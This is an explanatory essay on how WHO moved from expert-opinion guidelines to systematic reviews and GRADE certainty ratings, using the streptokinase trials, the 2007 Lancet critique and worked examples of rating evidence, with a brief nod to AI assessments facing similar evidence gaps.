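# WHO's move from expert opinion to graded evidence in guidelines, and whether AI assessments could follow

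## What WHO guidelines are and what counts as evidence for them

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for public health, advises governments and health workers on problems as different as newborn resuscitation and loneliness. It gives much of this advice through guidelines. For decades WHO relied mainly on expert committees to write them, a practice that *The use of evidence in WHO recommendations* (Oxman, Lavis and Fretheim, 2007) sharply criticised. WHO now expects its recommendations to be backed by a systematic search for research and a formal rating of confidence in the findings, using a method called GRADE. The reform did not settle when expert judgment may replace studies, a question that also matters well outside medicine.

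### Who writes the guidelines and who depends on them

A WHO guideline is any WHO document that contains recommendations on health interventions or policies, whatever its title. Under WHO's internal rules, a "consensus statement" or a "protocol" is a guideline if it even implies a recommendation, while a manufacturing standard for vaccines is not. Saluja, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Improving WHO's understanding of WHO guideline uptake and use in Member States*, counted 439 guidelines from 2007 to 2020. Of the 273 in English, only 151 were called "guidelines". The subjects are also varied, and WHO (2026) lists milk fortification, endometriosis and tests for viral haemorrhagic fevers among its plans for 2026 and 2027.

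A WHO guideline usually starts when a member state or a WHO country office asks for advice. Under the second edition of WHO's handbook for guideline development (WHO, 2014), a steering group of WHO staff drafts the scope, and a panel called the guideline development group helps to frame the questions. A separate team then reviews the research, the panel writes the recommendations, and outside reviewers comment on the draft. The Guidelines Review Committee, which WHO created in 2007, checks both the plan and the finished text. Companies may not pay for any of this work. In the first edition, WHO (2012) told its departments to allow at least US$300,000 and 9 to 12 months for an ordinary guideline, and two to three years for one that covered a whole disease.

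Rich countries can pay for that kind of work themselves. Many poorer ones lack the money or the trained people, and Saluja and colleagues found that member states used WHO's guidelines mostly as a reference when writing their own. Most countries, for example, adopted WHO's 2010 advice on who should get antiretroviral drugs, and which drugs, within two years. In *Do countries rely on the World Health Organization for translating research findings into clinical guidelines?*, Noor, Geldsetzer and colleagues (2016) examined what happened where WHO had given no detailed advice, using nutrition for adults with HIV as their case. Three placebo-controlled trials, in Botswana, Tanzania and Thailand, had reported that vitamin and mineral supplements slowed the disease or reduced deaths in patients not yet on antiretroviral drugs. WHO had offered one general paragraph on nutrition, which didn't mention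 supplements. Of the 18 national HIV guidelines they found in English-speaking sub-Saharan Africa, three specified whether to give a supplement, and none dealt with food subsidies.

That is one topic in one region, and a ministry short of money may have its own reasons for keeping quiet about food subsidies. Still, the pattern fits the quick adoption of the drug advice. It also means that a mistake in Geneva travels furthest where the fewest people are in a position to catch it. (Adoption on paper is not the same as practice, of course. Saluja and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of uptake in low- and middle-income countries and found that missing funds, training, laws and equipment often got in the way.)

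### One drug and 33 trials

Most heart attacks begin when a clot blocks an artery that feeds the heart muscle. Streptokinase, an intravenous drug, dissolves clots but can also cause bleeding. To find out whether it saves lives on balance, researchers ran 33 trials between 1959 and 1988.

The cheapest way to study such a drug is to use hospital records to compare patients who got it with patients who did not. This is an observational study, in which doctors decide who gets the drug and researchers only observe the results. Its main weakness is confounding, where another difference between the two groups affects the outcome and is mistaken for an effect of the treatment. Suppose a hospital has 500 sturdy patients, of whom 10% die, and 500 frail patients, of whom 30% die, and the drug has no effect. The doctors, worried about bleeding, give it to 400 of the sturdy patients and 100 of the frail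 ones. Of the 500 treated patients, 70 die (14%), while 130 of the 500 untreated patients die (26%), so the drug appears to have cut deaths nearly in half. Researchers can correct for a difference like frailty only if someone recorded it.

In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the drug. If the trial is large enough, the two groups will be about equally frail and similar in every other way, recorded or not. The Italian trial GISSI, which began in 1984, assigned almost 12,000 patients either to streptokinase plus usual care or to usual care alone. *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction* (Boesen and Gluud, 2024) reports that the risk of death was 19% lower with the drug, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 28%. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. Adding patients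 narrows the interval, but the interval accounts only for chance, so a badly run trial with enough patients will produce a very narrow interval around a wrong number.

Earlier trials were far smaller than GISSI. By 1973 researchers had completed eight, with a total of 2,432 patients, or about 300 each, and a trial of 300 will usually miss a benefit of this size. Someone who reads the eight reports separately may well conclude that nobody has proved anything. Meta-analysis combines the trials by averaging their results, giving more weight to more precise trials. The weight is commonly one divided by the square of the trial's standard error, so a trial with four times the patients counts for roughly four times as much.

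Lau, Antman and colleagues (1992), in *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction*, redid this calculation as of each new streptokinase trial. With the trials available by 1973, they got an odds ratio for death of 0.74, with a confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.92. An odds ratio divides the odds of dying with the drug by the odds of dying without it, so 1 would mean no difference, and here the whole interval is below 1. The next 25 trials, with 34,542 patients, barely changed the estimate and mainly narrowed the interval.

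### What the experts recommended in the meantime

In *A comparison of results of meta-analyses of randomized control trials and recommendations*, Antman, Lau and colleagues (1992), the same Boston group, collected review articles and textbook chapters on heart attack treatment from those years, including every edition of the general English-language textbooks. They compared the experts' advice on each treatment with the cumulative results of the trials.

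Expert advice and trial evidence often disagreed. Rennie and Chalmers (2009) quote the main figures in the James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*. Pooled trials could have shown that clot-dissolving drugs worked, but it took another 13 years before more than half the experts recommended them. For antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, the delay was 10 years, six of them after a meta-analysis had been published. Seven years after the trials had established a drop in deaths of about a fifth, 14 reviews still left the treatment out or called it experimental. Experts also made the opposite error. One class of drugs for irregular heartbeat turned out to raise mortality, and Antman and colleagues found several experts recommending treatments that did not improve survival or might do harm.

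These experts understood cardiology, but they wrote reviews in the way that was then normal, from the papers they knew and thought important, with no stated rule for what to include. Such a selection can favour trials that are famous, recent or consistent with the reviewer's own practice, and readers cannot tell when it does. Antman and colleagues wrote that finding and analysing all the trials had become "such a difficult and specialized task" that clinical experts needed better databases and new statistical techniques to do it in time. Other fields had the same problem. *Accumulating Research* (2014), a survey of cumulative meta-analyses, covers many treatments for which a review of the existing trials would have reduced uncertainty earlier. Without one, patients in later trials may have gone on receiving a placebo.

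### The systematic review and the question it answers

A systematic review finds, selects, appraises and combines all relevant studies by methods that the reviewers state in advance. It may include a meta-analysis, which combines the studies' results statistically, but a meta-analysis can also be done on a few selectively chosen trials. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* (Oxman, Schünemann and Fretheim, 2006) reprints a checklist, AMSTAR, that gives an idea of the work involved. Reviewers fix the question and the inclusion criteria before they start. They search at least two databases, and two people extract the data independently. They list the studies they included and those they rejected, judge the quality of each one, assess whether the results are similar enough to combine, and look for signs that trials with disappointing results went unpublished. These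 steps let an outsider find where the reviewers went wrong, though they don't make the reviewers wiser than a good textbook author.

Before anyone starts the review, WHO's panels write their key questions in a standard form called PICO, for population, intervention, comparator and outcome. For streptokinase, the question might be: in adults with a suspected heart attack (population), does intravenous streptokinase added to usual care (intervention), compared with usual care alone (comparator), reduce deaths within five weeks (outcome)? Changing any of the four parts makes it a different question, and different studies may then be relevant.

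Boesen and Gluud object to the streptokinase story largely on PICO grounds. The early trials used different comparators and measured deaths at different times. Some tested the drug against heparin, which also acts on clotting, and others against placebo, glucose or nothing. Some investigators counted deaths at three weeks and others at six months. Several of the larger trials were also unblinded, meaning that doctors or patients knew who had received the drug, and it was unclear how some investigators had randomized their patients. Boesen and Gluud conclude that nobody should have pooled these trials.

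Boesen and Gluud add a statistical objection. An analyst who tests for significance after every new trial has many chances to find a significant result by luck, and so should require a more extreme result while the total number of patients is small. With such a threshold, and setting aside the trials' other faults, the evidence became conclusive in 1985, when both GISSI and the even larger ISIS-II, with 17,187 patients, were already under way. Boesen and Gluud disclose that they work at the Copenhagen unit that developed this technique and that they registered no protocol beforehand. The differences between the trials are clear even without the technique.

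If the reanalysis is right, most experts came round to clot-dissolving drugs at about the time good evidence for them arrived, and their earlier caution was reasonable, whatever their reasons for it. The 13-year delay is counted from 1973, so it ended in 1986, the year the GISSI investigators published. The reanalysis does not excuse the 14 reviews that lagged years behind the large trials, though, and it has no bearing on the antiplatelet drugs or the drugs for irregular heartbeat. The case against unsystematic reviewing therefore still holds, but on somewhat less evidence than its best-known example suggests.

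### The evidence hierarchy and the place of judgment

An older way to judge medical evidence was to rank it by study design. Versions differ, but systematic reviews of randomized trials usually come first, followed by single randomized trials, observational studies, reports on a few patients, and finally expert opinion. There are good reasons to rank expert opinion last. Oxman, Lavis and Fretheim point out that experts' opinions vary from one group to another and can differ from those of the people the advice affects, and that experts left to themselves tend to review research unsystematically.

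Ranking evidence by study design is quick and hard to manipulate, but crude. All the early streptokinase trials were labelled "randomized", yet Boesen and Gluud would trust hardly any of them. GRADE's developers kept study design as a starting point and added reasons to rate a body of evidence higher or lower.

The hierarchy's second weakness, which is harder to fix, is that it ranks expert judgment as the lowest kind of evidence, even though people also need judgment to assess every other kind. Someone has to decide which trials belong together and whether a result from Italian hospitals holds in rural Malawi. In 1985 the ISIS-II investigators reviewed the early trials and concluded that no plausible bias could explain the benefit. Boesen and Gluud reviewed much the same trials and found no reliable evidence in them. Both were using expert judgment to interpret studies, which every method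 requires. The disagreement about WHO's methods is mostly about using judgment in place of studies.

WHO (2023), in a supplement to the handbook, describes a comprehensive systematic review of benefits and harms as the normal foundation for a recommendation. In a public health emergency, however, WHO may have to answer within hours or days, and the 2014 handbook then permits recommendations based on expert opinion alone, provided that WHO documents the reasoning and names the sources. If the emergency continues, staff must review the evidence properly. A lack of time is easier to deal with, because the studies can come later, than cases where a trial would be unethical or impossible, or where the subject changes before anyone can finish a trial.

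Makers of international AI assessments are now in a similar position. Governments want to know what AI models can do and how well their safeguards work, but much of the available material is preprints, developers' reports on their own products and specialists' opinions. Developers also release new models faster than researchers can complete and review studies of the old ones.

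## The 2007 critique and the Guidelines Review Committee

WHO's reliance on expert committees had a legal basis. In 1951 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, adopted regulations that gave expert opinion the leading role in WHO's recommendations. The Assembly replaced the text in 1982 and has amended it several times since. Under WHO's *Regulations for Expert Advisory Panels and Committees*, the Director-General appoints specialists to standing panels and draws a committee from them for each meeting. Committees normally meet in private. Members may not vote on scientific questions, and anyone who disagrees can have their opinion and reasons recorded in the report. The committee must approve its report before the meeting closes.

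The regulations cover geographical balance, gender balance, quorum and working languages, and they forbid members to take instructions from governments. They contain no rule on how the experts should find or weigh research. A group that has to agree on a text by the end of a meeting also has little time for a literature search. WHO still uses the system, and in November 2021 it counted 35 expert advisory panels with 356 members.

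Pressure for stricter methods came partly from a dispute over blood pressure guidelines, which WHO and the International Society of Hypertension issued in 1999. Imaging Technology News (2007) reported critics' complaints that the guidelines favoured expensive drugs over cheaper ones without proof of added benefit. *WHO, guidelines and evidence*, a slide presentation for WHO (Hill, 2007), quotes another objection, that the guidelines' definition of normal blood pressure would class about 45% of the population, and nearly 60% of the elderly, as hypertensive. In 2000 WHO decided to document the evidence for all its guidelines by a defined method, and in 2003 its leadership approved the "Guidelines for WHO Guidelines". These called for systematic reviews of an intervention's effects, open consideration of values, and a plan for getting the advice used. However, WHO set up nothing to help departments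 follow these rules or to check whether they did.

### What the directors told the researchers

Oxman and colleagues interviewed department directors, or people the directors had named, at WHO headquarters between September 2003 and February 2004. They invited 23 departments, and 21 took part. Five of these produced no formal recommendations, which left 17 interviews with 21 people in 16 departments. These departments had a total of close to 1,000 staff and, by the directors' estimates, published about 180 reports containing recommendations each year. Each interview lasted up to an hour and dealt mainly with one or two guidelines the interviewee chose. Two researchers analysed the interviews independently and sent each interviewee a summary to correct.

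Almost every department had convened experts. Only a few directors had used systematic reviews, one had graded the quality of the evidence, and none had given the experts a concise summary of the benefits, harms and costs of each option. Many had relied instead on background papers, some written by the participating experts according to their own conventions. Other directors had left the evidence entirely to the experts, and one admitted, "We should have conducted a literature search."

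Harms got even less attention. Only a couple of directors mentioned using data on them, and only for clinical interventions, chiefly drugs. Several thought that following their department's advice could do no harm. "No harms are likely," one explained, "since the recommendations were made by the top experts." Top experts had also made many of the old recommendations on heart attacks. In another department, the experts had discussed harms only implicitly because they feared that dwelling on them would make the document less useful to countries campaigning for disease control.

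The meetings had few rules. One director said that the weighing of values "basically reflected the composition of the panel". Another said that the search for consensus usually ended in the lowest common denominator or the view of one strong personality. Departments short of time sometimes called a document a "technical consultation" because people expected less rigour from one. The director who described this practice also asked, "Should there be a guideline for urgent recommendations?"

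The researchers then closely read four clinical guidelines, on tuberculosis, malaria drugs, childhood illness and antiretroviral therapy for HIV. Three had no methods section, and the fourth had one of less than a page. None itemised its recommendations or tied them explicitly to evidence. Three cited between one and four systematic reviews. The HIV guideline followed a year of meetings involving more than 200 people from over 60 countries, while the malaria recommendations came out of a two-day consultation in Geneva.

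### How much the study could show

Oxman and colleagues' finding that WHO departments were not following the 2003 rules is weaker than it looks, because the interviews began within months of the rules' approval and covered guidelines that were already finished. The four documents the researchers read date from 1997 to 2003, and one director pointed out that the rules had appeared after work on the guideline began. The directors' plans are better evidence, and only two directors intended to use the rules in future.

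The finding about WHO's ordinary practice doesn't depend on the 2003 rules. By then many other organisations reported using systematic methods, and an unpublished in-house review had just found that the vast majority of WHO guidelines failed most criteria of AGREE, a standard checklist for guideline quality. *The Use of Research Evidence in Two International Organizations' Recommendations about Health Systems* (2009) also cites an independent 2005 study by Nahar Kabir and Holmgren, which found that WHO did not use systematic reviews widely.

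Oxman and colleagues chose clinical guidelines because these were the most likely to be based on trials and to meet current standards. If even these lacked a methods section, a document on tobacco legislation or bioterrorism probably did no better. But four hand-picked documents cannot show what share of WHO's output had the same faults, and a missing methods section doesn't prove that research was missing. The childhood illness guideline's developers, for example, had run six studies to fill gaps in the data and had field-tested their training course, though a reader would still have struggled to connect that work to a particular recommendation. Oxman and colleagues also did not compare WHO's advice with the evidence, as Antman and colleagues had done for advice on heart attacks, so they could not say how often WHO's advice was wrong.

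Directors may have named evidence as an area for improvement because they knew what the interviewers hoped to hear, a risk the researchers acknowledged. If so, WHO was less ready for reform than it sounded. Oxman also had a professional interest in the remedy, since he belonged to both WHO's Advisory Committee on Health Research and the group developing GRADE. That interest is a reason to examine the interpretation closely, though it can hardly explain the three missing methods sections.

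### The reaction in 2007

The Lancet published the study online in May 2007, a week before the World Health Assembly. Its editor, Richard Horton, told reporters that the study was "a pretty seismic event" and accused WHO of refusing to put science first. Tikki Pang, WHO's director of research policy, accepted that the criticism had merit. "We know our credibility is at stake," Pang said, blaming a lack of time, information and money. WHO officials added that the evidence often did not exist, especially for poor countries, and that in an outbreak the facts change from week to week. Both points are true, but a systematic review can establish that nobody has done the studies, which readers of a recommendation need to know.

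WHO proposed a committee to oversee all its guidelines. A Lancet editorial of 19 May, quoted in Scitizen's *WHO-Recommendations not Based on Best Evidence* (2007), welcomed the plan but warned that WHO would need "considerable resources" to keep it going. The French drug bulletin Prescrire was more worried about where WHO's money came from. Its *WHO: do as we say, not as we do* (2007) reported that 72.4% of WHO's funding for 2006–2007 came from outside member states' required contributions, including some private money, and demanded that all outside experts declare their conflicts of interest.

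In September The Lancet printed three letters and a reply under the title *Use of evidence in WHO recommendations*. The letters were from Peterson, Curtis and colleagues (2007), Kelly, Campbell and colleagues (2007) and Elliott and Gruen (2007), and the reply was from Oxman, Lavis and Fretheim (2007). The letter from Peterson and colleagues concerned family planning, where WHO could point to a better record. In slides from 2005, WHO's reproductive health department said that its contraceptive guidance followed the 2003 rules and used systematic reviews. Four of the five people who signed the letter from Kelly and colleagues had written about WHO's use of evidence the previous December. In *Accessing and understanding the evidence*, Duke, Campbell and colleagues (2006) observed that practice varied between departments and that few health workers in developing countries had a chance to help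 choose and weigh the evidence.

Such variation is consistent with the study, in which a few departments did use systematic reviews. The variation was itself a problem for health ministries, because they usually couldn't tell which kind of department had produced a WHO document.

### Sixteen reviews and a new committee

WHO started looking for a remedy in 2005, two years before the study appeared, by asking its Advisory Committee on Health Research how to make better use of research in recommendations. The committee set up a subcommittee to collect background material. Oxman and colleagues, this time with the methodologist Holger Schünemann, wrote 16 reviews for it and published them in late 2006. The reviews cover the stages of making a guideline in order, starting with setting priorities, choosing a panel and managing conflicts of interest, then selecting and grading evidence, and finally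 costs, equity, local adaptation and whether the guideline is used.

For each review, the authors agreed on key questions with the subcommittee, and the first author searched the literature and wrote a draft. They looked first for existing systematic reviews, then for other research on methods, and used descriptive papers where they found little of either. They stated that these were not full systematic reviews. For priority setting, one of the topics with little research, they cited a ten-year-old review that had found only three relevant articles, and they based their answers partly on what other organisations did and on "logical arguments". The case for a particular way of choosing topics was closer to informed opinion than the case for reviewing trials systematically, which was supported by decades of heart attack research.

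Hill was also presenting GRADE in March 2007, two months before the Lancet study came out, with a worked example on preventing severe bleeding after childbirth. *World Health Organization guideline development* (Sinclair, Isba and colleagues, 2013) describes the Guidelines Review Committee as WHO's response to the Lancet study. That is partly right, but much of the method was already in place. The study probably did most to make the problem public and action hard to postpone.

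The Director-General established the committee in 2007, according to WHO's *Handbook for Guideline Development* (2014), though *Making WHO recommendations more responsive*, a 2014 article in WHO's Bulletin, gives the date as 2008. Its main power is that WHO may not publish recommendations without its approval. The 2003 rules had no such sanction. WHO phased in the new requirements through transitional rules. In its March 2010 handbook, WHO told staff that they could reuse recommendations in a compilation if the committee had cleared them in 2009 or later, and that older or outside ones needed a separate quality check.

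### How a guideline gets through

A department that wants to write a guideline first needs its director's agreement. It then forms a steering group, which drafts a planning proposal with the scope, the intended readers, the questions in PICO form, the proposed panel and a timetable. The proposal goes to the Guidelines Review Committee, which meets monthly and has about 30 members, including people from every WHO region and some from outside the organisation. The committee checks whether the plan follows the handbook. The department can begin work once the committee approves the proposal, and otherwise revises and resubmits it.

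The work is divided among several groups, whose usual size and duties under the 2014 handbook are as follows.

| Group | Members | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Steering group | 4 to 10 WHO staff from the departments and regions concerned | Drafts the scope and questions, selects the other groups, manages the process and oversees the writing |
| Guideline development group (the panel) | 10 to 20 unpaid outsiders: subject experts, future users, people the advice will affect | Settles the questions, ranks the outcomes, interprets the evidence and makes the recommendations |
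| Systematic review team | 2 to 6 or more reviewers, usually under contract | Finds, appraises and combines the studies, and rates the certainty of the evidence |
| Methodologist | One specialist in guideline methods | Checks the ratings and helps the panel to move from evidence to recommendations |
| External review group | 5 to 20 people with an interest in the subject | Looks for errors, missing data and practical problems in the draft |

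The most important separation is between the people who review the evidence and the panel. At the time of the interviews, the same specialists might choose the papers, summarise them and decide what they meant. Now the panel receives a review that it did not write. Subject experts still sit on the panel, but WHO warns that they should not dominate it, and nobody with strong views on the treatments should chair it. The panel normally decides by consensus, and the steering group and chair must agree beforehand on what happens if consensus fails. External reviewers cannot rewrite a recommendation, but the panel must meet to discuss any serious objection they raise.

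When the text is finished, the department returns it to the committee. The members check whether the department followed the approved plan, whether the recommendations are clear enough to act on, and whether the document reports everything it should. They can again approve it or send it back for revision. An assistant director-general or a regional director then gives final clearance.

The committee does not judge the technical content at either stage, and with 30 people covering everything from malaria to school meals, it is hard to see how it could. In principle it could pass a recommendation that most of its members thought mistaken, as long as the panel had reached it properly. The quality of the advice therefore still depends on the panel and the review team.

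Two features of the system address complaints from the 2003–04 interviews. A department can no longer avoid scrutiny by calling its document a technical consultation. WHO also created the urgent procedure that one director had asked for. During a public health emergency, a department can produce a "rapid advice guideline" in one to three months, with a faster evidence review, but must still submit it to the committee twice. WHO warns staff that these shortcuts can leave a high risk of bias.

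### Conflicts of interest

The regulations for expert committees require members to disclose any potential conflict of interest. The handbook is stricter about how WHO handles those conflicts. Everyone WHO considers for a panel must declare their interests before appointment, and anyone with a major conflict, financial or otherwise, cannot join. For a minor conflict, WHO may exclude the member from part of a meeting or balance the panel with people who hold other views. The review team and the methodologist must also file declarations, as must external reviewers unless they represent an organisation.

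The steering group collects and assesses the declarations with the department's director and, where needed, WHO's ethics office. The department that wants the guideline therefore does much of the checking of its own panel. This is practical because its staff know the field and its disputes, but they may have to turn away specialists they have worked with for years.

WHO does not allow funders to influence a guideline's recommendations. A foundation may send an observer to the panel's meetings, but the observer cannot contribute to the review or the decisions. Employees of a government agency that pays for a guideline should normally stay off the panel, though WHO may include them if their expertise is essential and it manages the link as a conflict of interest. These rules cover influence over a single guideline and do not address Prescrire's larger worry that donors who supply most of the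 budget can affect which guidelines WHO writes. A donor, the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, also paid for the handbook itself.

### The state of the handbook

Since 2014, WHO has expanded its rules with five extra online chapters (on strong recommendations from low-quality evidence, qualitative research, group decision-making, diagnostic tests and complex interventions) and a 2023 supplement on which evidence may inform a recommendation. A full revision is overdue by WHO's own timetable. In June 2026, the WHO Guidelines Review Committee's web page still carried the notice "Handbook update under development 2025", and the second edition was still the latest available.

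## Certainty of evidence and how GRADE rates it

For each outcome that matters to a WHO panel, the review team supplies an estimate of the effect and a rating of how certain that estimate is. The team rates certainty using GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which an international working group of methodologists introduced in 2004 and still revises. Cochrane, which produces many of the world's systematic reviews, also recommends GRADE. The working group needed more than a decade to settle what a rating meant.

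### What the rating refers to

In GRADE, certainty of evidence is the certainty that the true effect lies on one side of a chosen threshold or within a chosen range. The threshold may be zero, in which case raters assess whether there is any effect, or it may be the smallest effect that patients would consider important. *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence* (Hultcrantz, Rind and colleagues, 2017) replaced the group's first definition, which was the extent of one's confidence that an estimate is correct. Taken literally, that definition meant rating confidence in an exact figure, but nobody believes that a drug prevents exactly 25 deaths per 1,000 patients, and no decision depends on whether the true figure is 24 or 26. Older texts call the same concept "quality of evidence" or "confidence in the estimates".

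Hultcrantz and colleagues use an example to show that certainty differs from both effect size and statistical significance. Nine trials with about 28,000 patients compared shorter and longer courses of two anti-clotting drugs after a heart artery stent. Per 1,000 patients a year, the longer course led to 2 more deaths (from 0 to 4 more), 8 fewer heart attacks (from 12 to 2 fewer) and no difference in strokes (from 2 fewer to 2 more). Raters could be highly certain that the effect on deaths is small. The result for strokes is not statistically significant, but its interval is narrow enough to be good evidence of little or no effect. The result for heart attacks is statistically significant, but results varied between trials and the true reduction could be anything from trivial to moderate, so there is only low certainty that it is small.

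Certainty also differs from the quality of a single study, because raters assess all the studies of one outcome together. A flawless trial of 60 patients still leaves a wide confidence interval, and two flawless trials can contradict each other. A single trial can also provide good evidence on one outcome and poor evidence on another, for example if the investigators traced every death but lost half the quality-of-life questionnaires.

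The threshold depends on what people stand to gain or lose, so the same trials can produce different ratings in different places. WHO, however, has to write one guideline for rich and poor countries. For example, ticagrelor, a drug for patients who have had a heart attack, may prevent about one death a year per 100 patients. A rich country might pay for an even smaller benefit, and could be highly certain that the drug meets its threshold. A poor country that had to give up other treatments to afford the drug might want ten deaths prevented per 100, and could be just as certain that the drug does not meet its threshold.

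### The starting level and the reasons to rate down

GRADE has four levels of certainty. *Methods for the Development of Healthcare Practice Recommendations Using Systematic Reviews*, a guide for guideline writers, gives the standard definitions, which still refer to how close the true effect is to the estimate. The suggested wording comes from *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), part of a simplified version of the method.

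| Level | What raters believe about the true effect | Wording for an important benefit |
|---|---|---|
| High | It is close to the estimate | The treatment has an important benefit |
| Moderate | It is probably close, but could be substantially different | The treatment likely has an important benefit |
| Low | It may be substantially different | The treatment may have an important benefit |
| Very low | It is likely to be substantially different | We are very uncertain whether there is a benefit |

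Evidence from randomized trials starts at high certainty, and evidence from observational studies starts at low because of the risk of confounding. Some researchers dispute this rule, and it has exceptions. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of more than 97,000 people who had an outpatient colonoscopy, in which 0.85 per 1,000 suffered a perforated bowel. People who haven't had the procedure almost never suffer this injury within a given month, so the study provides high-certainty evidence of harm even without a comparison group.

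Raters can lower the rating one or two levels from its starting level for each of five problems: risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias.

Risk of bias is the chance that a study's design or conduct pushed its result away from the truth, for example because doctors could foresee which treatment the next patient would get, or because many patients dropped out. Reviewers label each study as low or high risk. If the high-risk studies carry most of the weight in the pooled result (Core GRADE suggests cut-offs of 55% or 65%), reviewers normally lower the certainty rating. Otherwise, they compare the results of the two groups. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, three low-risk trials found that the drugs shortened hospital stays by 1 day, while six high-risk trials found a reduction of 4.4 days. The reviewers used only the low-risk trials and did not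 lower the rating. If the two groups had agreed, the reviewers could have pooled all nine trials, since a study with poor safeguards may still produce an accurate result.

Raters must also decide how many flaws put a study at high risk of bias. Guyatt and colleagues describe reviews that set the threshold at one, two and three flawed items. They call one or two reasonable and anything higher questionable, and admit that nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias.

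Results are inconsistent when they vary between studies by more than chance would explain and the difference remains unexplained. A common measure is I², the estimated share of the variation that is not due to chance. Raters cannot rely on it alone. In the stent trials, I² was a modest 36%, but the relative risk of a heart attack ranged from 0.49 (about half the risk) to 1.08 (a slight increase). Hultcrantz and colleagues judged the inconsistency serious.

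Indirectness means that the studies differ from the question in some part of PICO. The patients may be younger than those the panel has in mind, the comparator may be a treatment that good hospitals no longer use, or the trial may have stopped too soon. Surrogate outcomes, which stand in for what patients care about, are a particular worry. The drugs for irregular heartbeat that turned out to raise mortality did suppress irregular beats, so they would have looked beneficial in a trial that measured only heart rhythm.

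Publication bias arises when a study's results affect whether it gets published. The US Food and Drug Administration had 74 antidepressant trials on its register and judged 38 of them positive. Journals published 37 of those 38. Of the 36 trials not judged positive, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. A reviewer who read only the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of them apparently positive.

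Usually no such register is available, so reviewers have to guess at what is missing. With ten or more studies, they can plot each result against its precision. The results of small studies should scatter evenly around those of large ones, so a gap where small studies with disappointing results should appear suggests that some went unpublished. Reviewers also suspect publication bias when the trials are all small and funded by the manufacturer. In Core GRADE, they can rate publication bias only as "undetected" or "strongly suspected", and only the second lowers the certainty rating.

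### The reasons to rate up

Raters can also move evidence from observational studies up from low if the studies have no other serious weaknesses, for example when the effect is large. They consider going up one level if the relative risk is above 2 or below 0.5, and two levels if it is above 5 or below 0.2. A confounder would have to be very powerful to produce such a result alone. In observational studies, the odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, which is enough to move the evidence from low to moderate.

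Another reason is a dose-response gradient, in which larger doses go with larger effects. But a gradient can mislead, as it did in several studies that found a higher risk of pancreatic cancer in people who drank more coffee. The cause was smoking, and heavier smokers also drank more coffee.

The remaining reason to rate up applies when the likely confounding would work against the finding. If the doctors in the earlier streptokinase example had given the drug mainly to frail patients, and treated patients had still died less often, frailty would have hidden part of the benefit and the true effect would be larger than the observed one. Core GRADE leaves this reason out but keeps large effects and dose-response as reasons to rate up.

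### A worked example

Suppose that eight randomized trials, with about 3,100 patients in total, have compared an invented drug with placebo. Without the drug, 100 of every 1,000 patients go into hospital within a year. The pooled relative risk is 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.95. To turn these figures into numbers of patients, the review team multiplies the baseline risk by each of them:

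- 100 × 0.75 = 75 admissions, or 25 fewer per 1,000 (the best estimate)
- 100 × 0.60 = 60 admissions, or 40 fewer (the favourable end of the interval)
- 100 × 0.95 = 95 admissions, or 5 fewer (the unfavourable end)

The evidence starts at high certainty. The trials were well run, had consistent results and enrolled the right kind of patient, and the team sees no sign of unpublished studies, so imprecision is the only remaining factor that could lower the rating.

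The panel has decided that the drug is worth taking only if it prevents at least 10 admissions per 1,000. The best estimate of 25 is above this threshold, so the team rates its certainty that the true reduction is 10 or more. But the interval extends down to 5, which is below the threshold, so the team rates down one level, to moderate, and reports that the drug likely reduces admissions by an important amount.

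If the panel had asked only whether the drug reduces admissions at all, the threshold would have been zero. The rating would have stayed high because the whole interval is on one side of zero. With the threshold of 10, the trials would need about 5,000 patients in total for a high rating, assuming the estimate stayed at 0.75.

Guyatt and colleagues describe pooled trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia that showed 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a confidence interval from 52 to 6 fewer. Reviewers would rate this evidence down for imprecision if they set the smallest reduction that matters at 10 deaths per 1,000, but not if they set it at 5. Choosing that threshold is a value judgment, and here it changes the rating of the evidence.

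Baseline risk also matters. The next table applies the invented drug's relative risk to three groups of patients, on the assumption that it is the same in each. The threshold is still 10.

| Admissions per 1,000 without the drug | Fewer with the drug (95% interval) | Claim that the team rates | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 (8 to 1) | The reduction is too small to matter | High |
| 100 | 25 (40 to 5) | The reduction is large enough to matter | Moderate |
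| 300 | 75 (120 to 15) | The reduction is large enough to matter | High |

Some imprecise results lose two levels of certainty. A review of lower steroid doses for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, estimated 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. Because that range includes both an important benefit and an important harm, "may" describes the result better than "likely".

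A narrow confidence interval can be misleading too, because large effects in small trials tend to shrink or disappear as more patients are studied. When the relative reduction is more than 30% or 40%, raters check whether the trials together have as many patients as one properly planned trial would need. A trial designed to detect a relative reduction of 25% from a baseline risk of 10% would need about 4,000 patients.

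The invented drug also causes severe dizziness in 8 more patients per 1,000 (from 1 to 18 more), and the panel considers an increase of 5 per 1,000 an important harm. The certainty rating drops one level because the interval crosses that threshold, and another because most of the trials lost contact with patients who had stopped taking the drug. The certainty of the evidence on dizziness is therefore low. If the panel regards both outcomes as critical to its decision, the overall certainty is also low, because the overall rating normally cannot be higher than the lowest rating among the critical outcomes.

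This rule keeps a well-studied benefit from hiding a poorly studied harm, a real danger at WHO when few directors mentioned using data on harms. But the rule is crude, because an uncertain side effect can lower the overall rating even when the effect, at any plausible size, would not change the decision. Hultcrantz and colleagues called it an interim approximation until the working group found a way to rate the certainty of the net benefit. The panel then weighs the overall rating with other considerations, such as values and costs, before making a strong or conditional recommendation.

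### Whether raters agree

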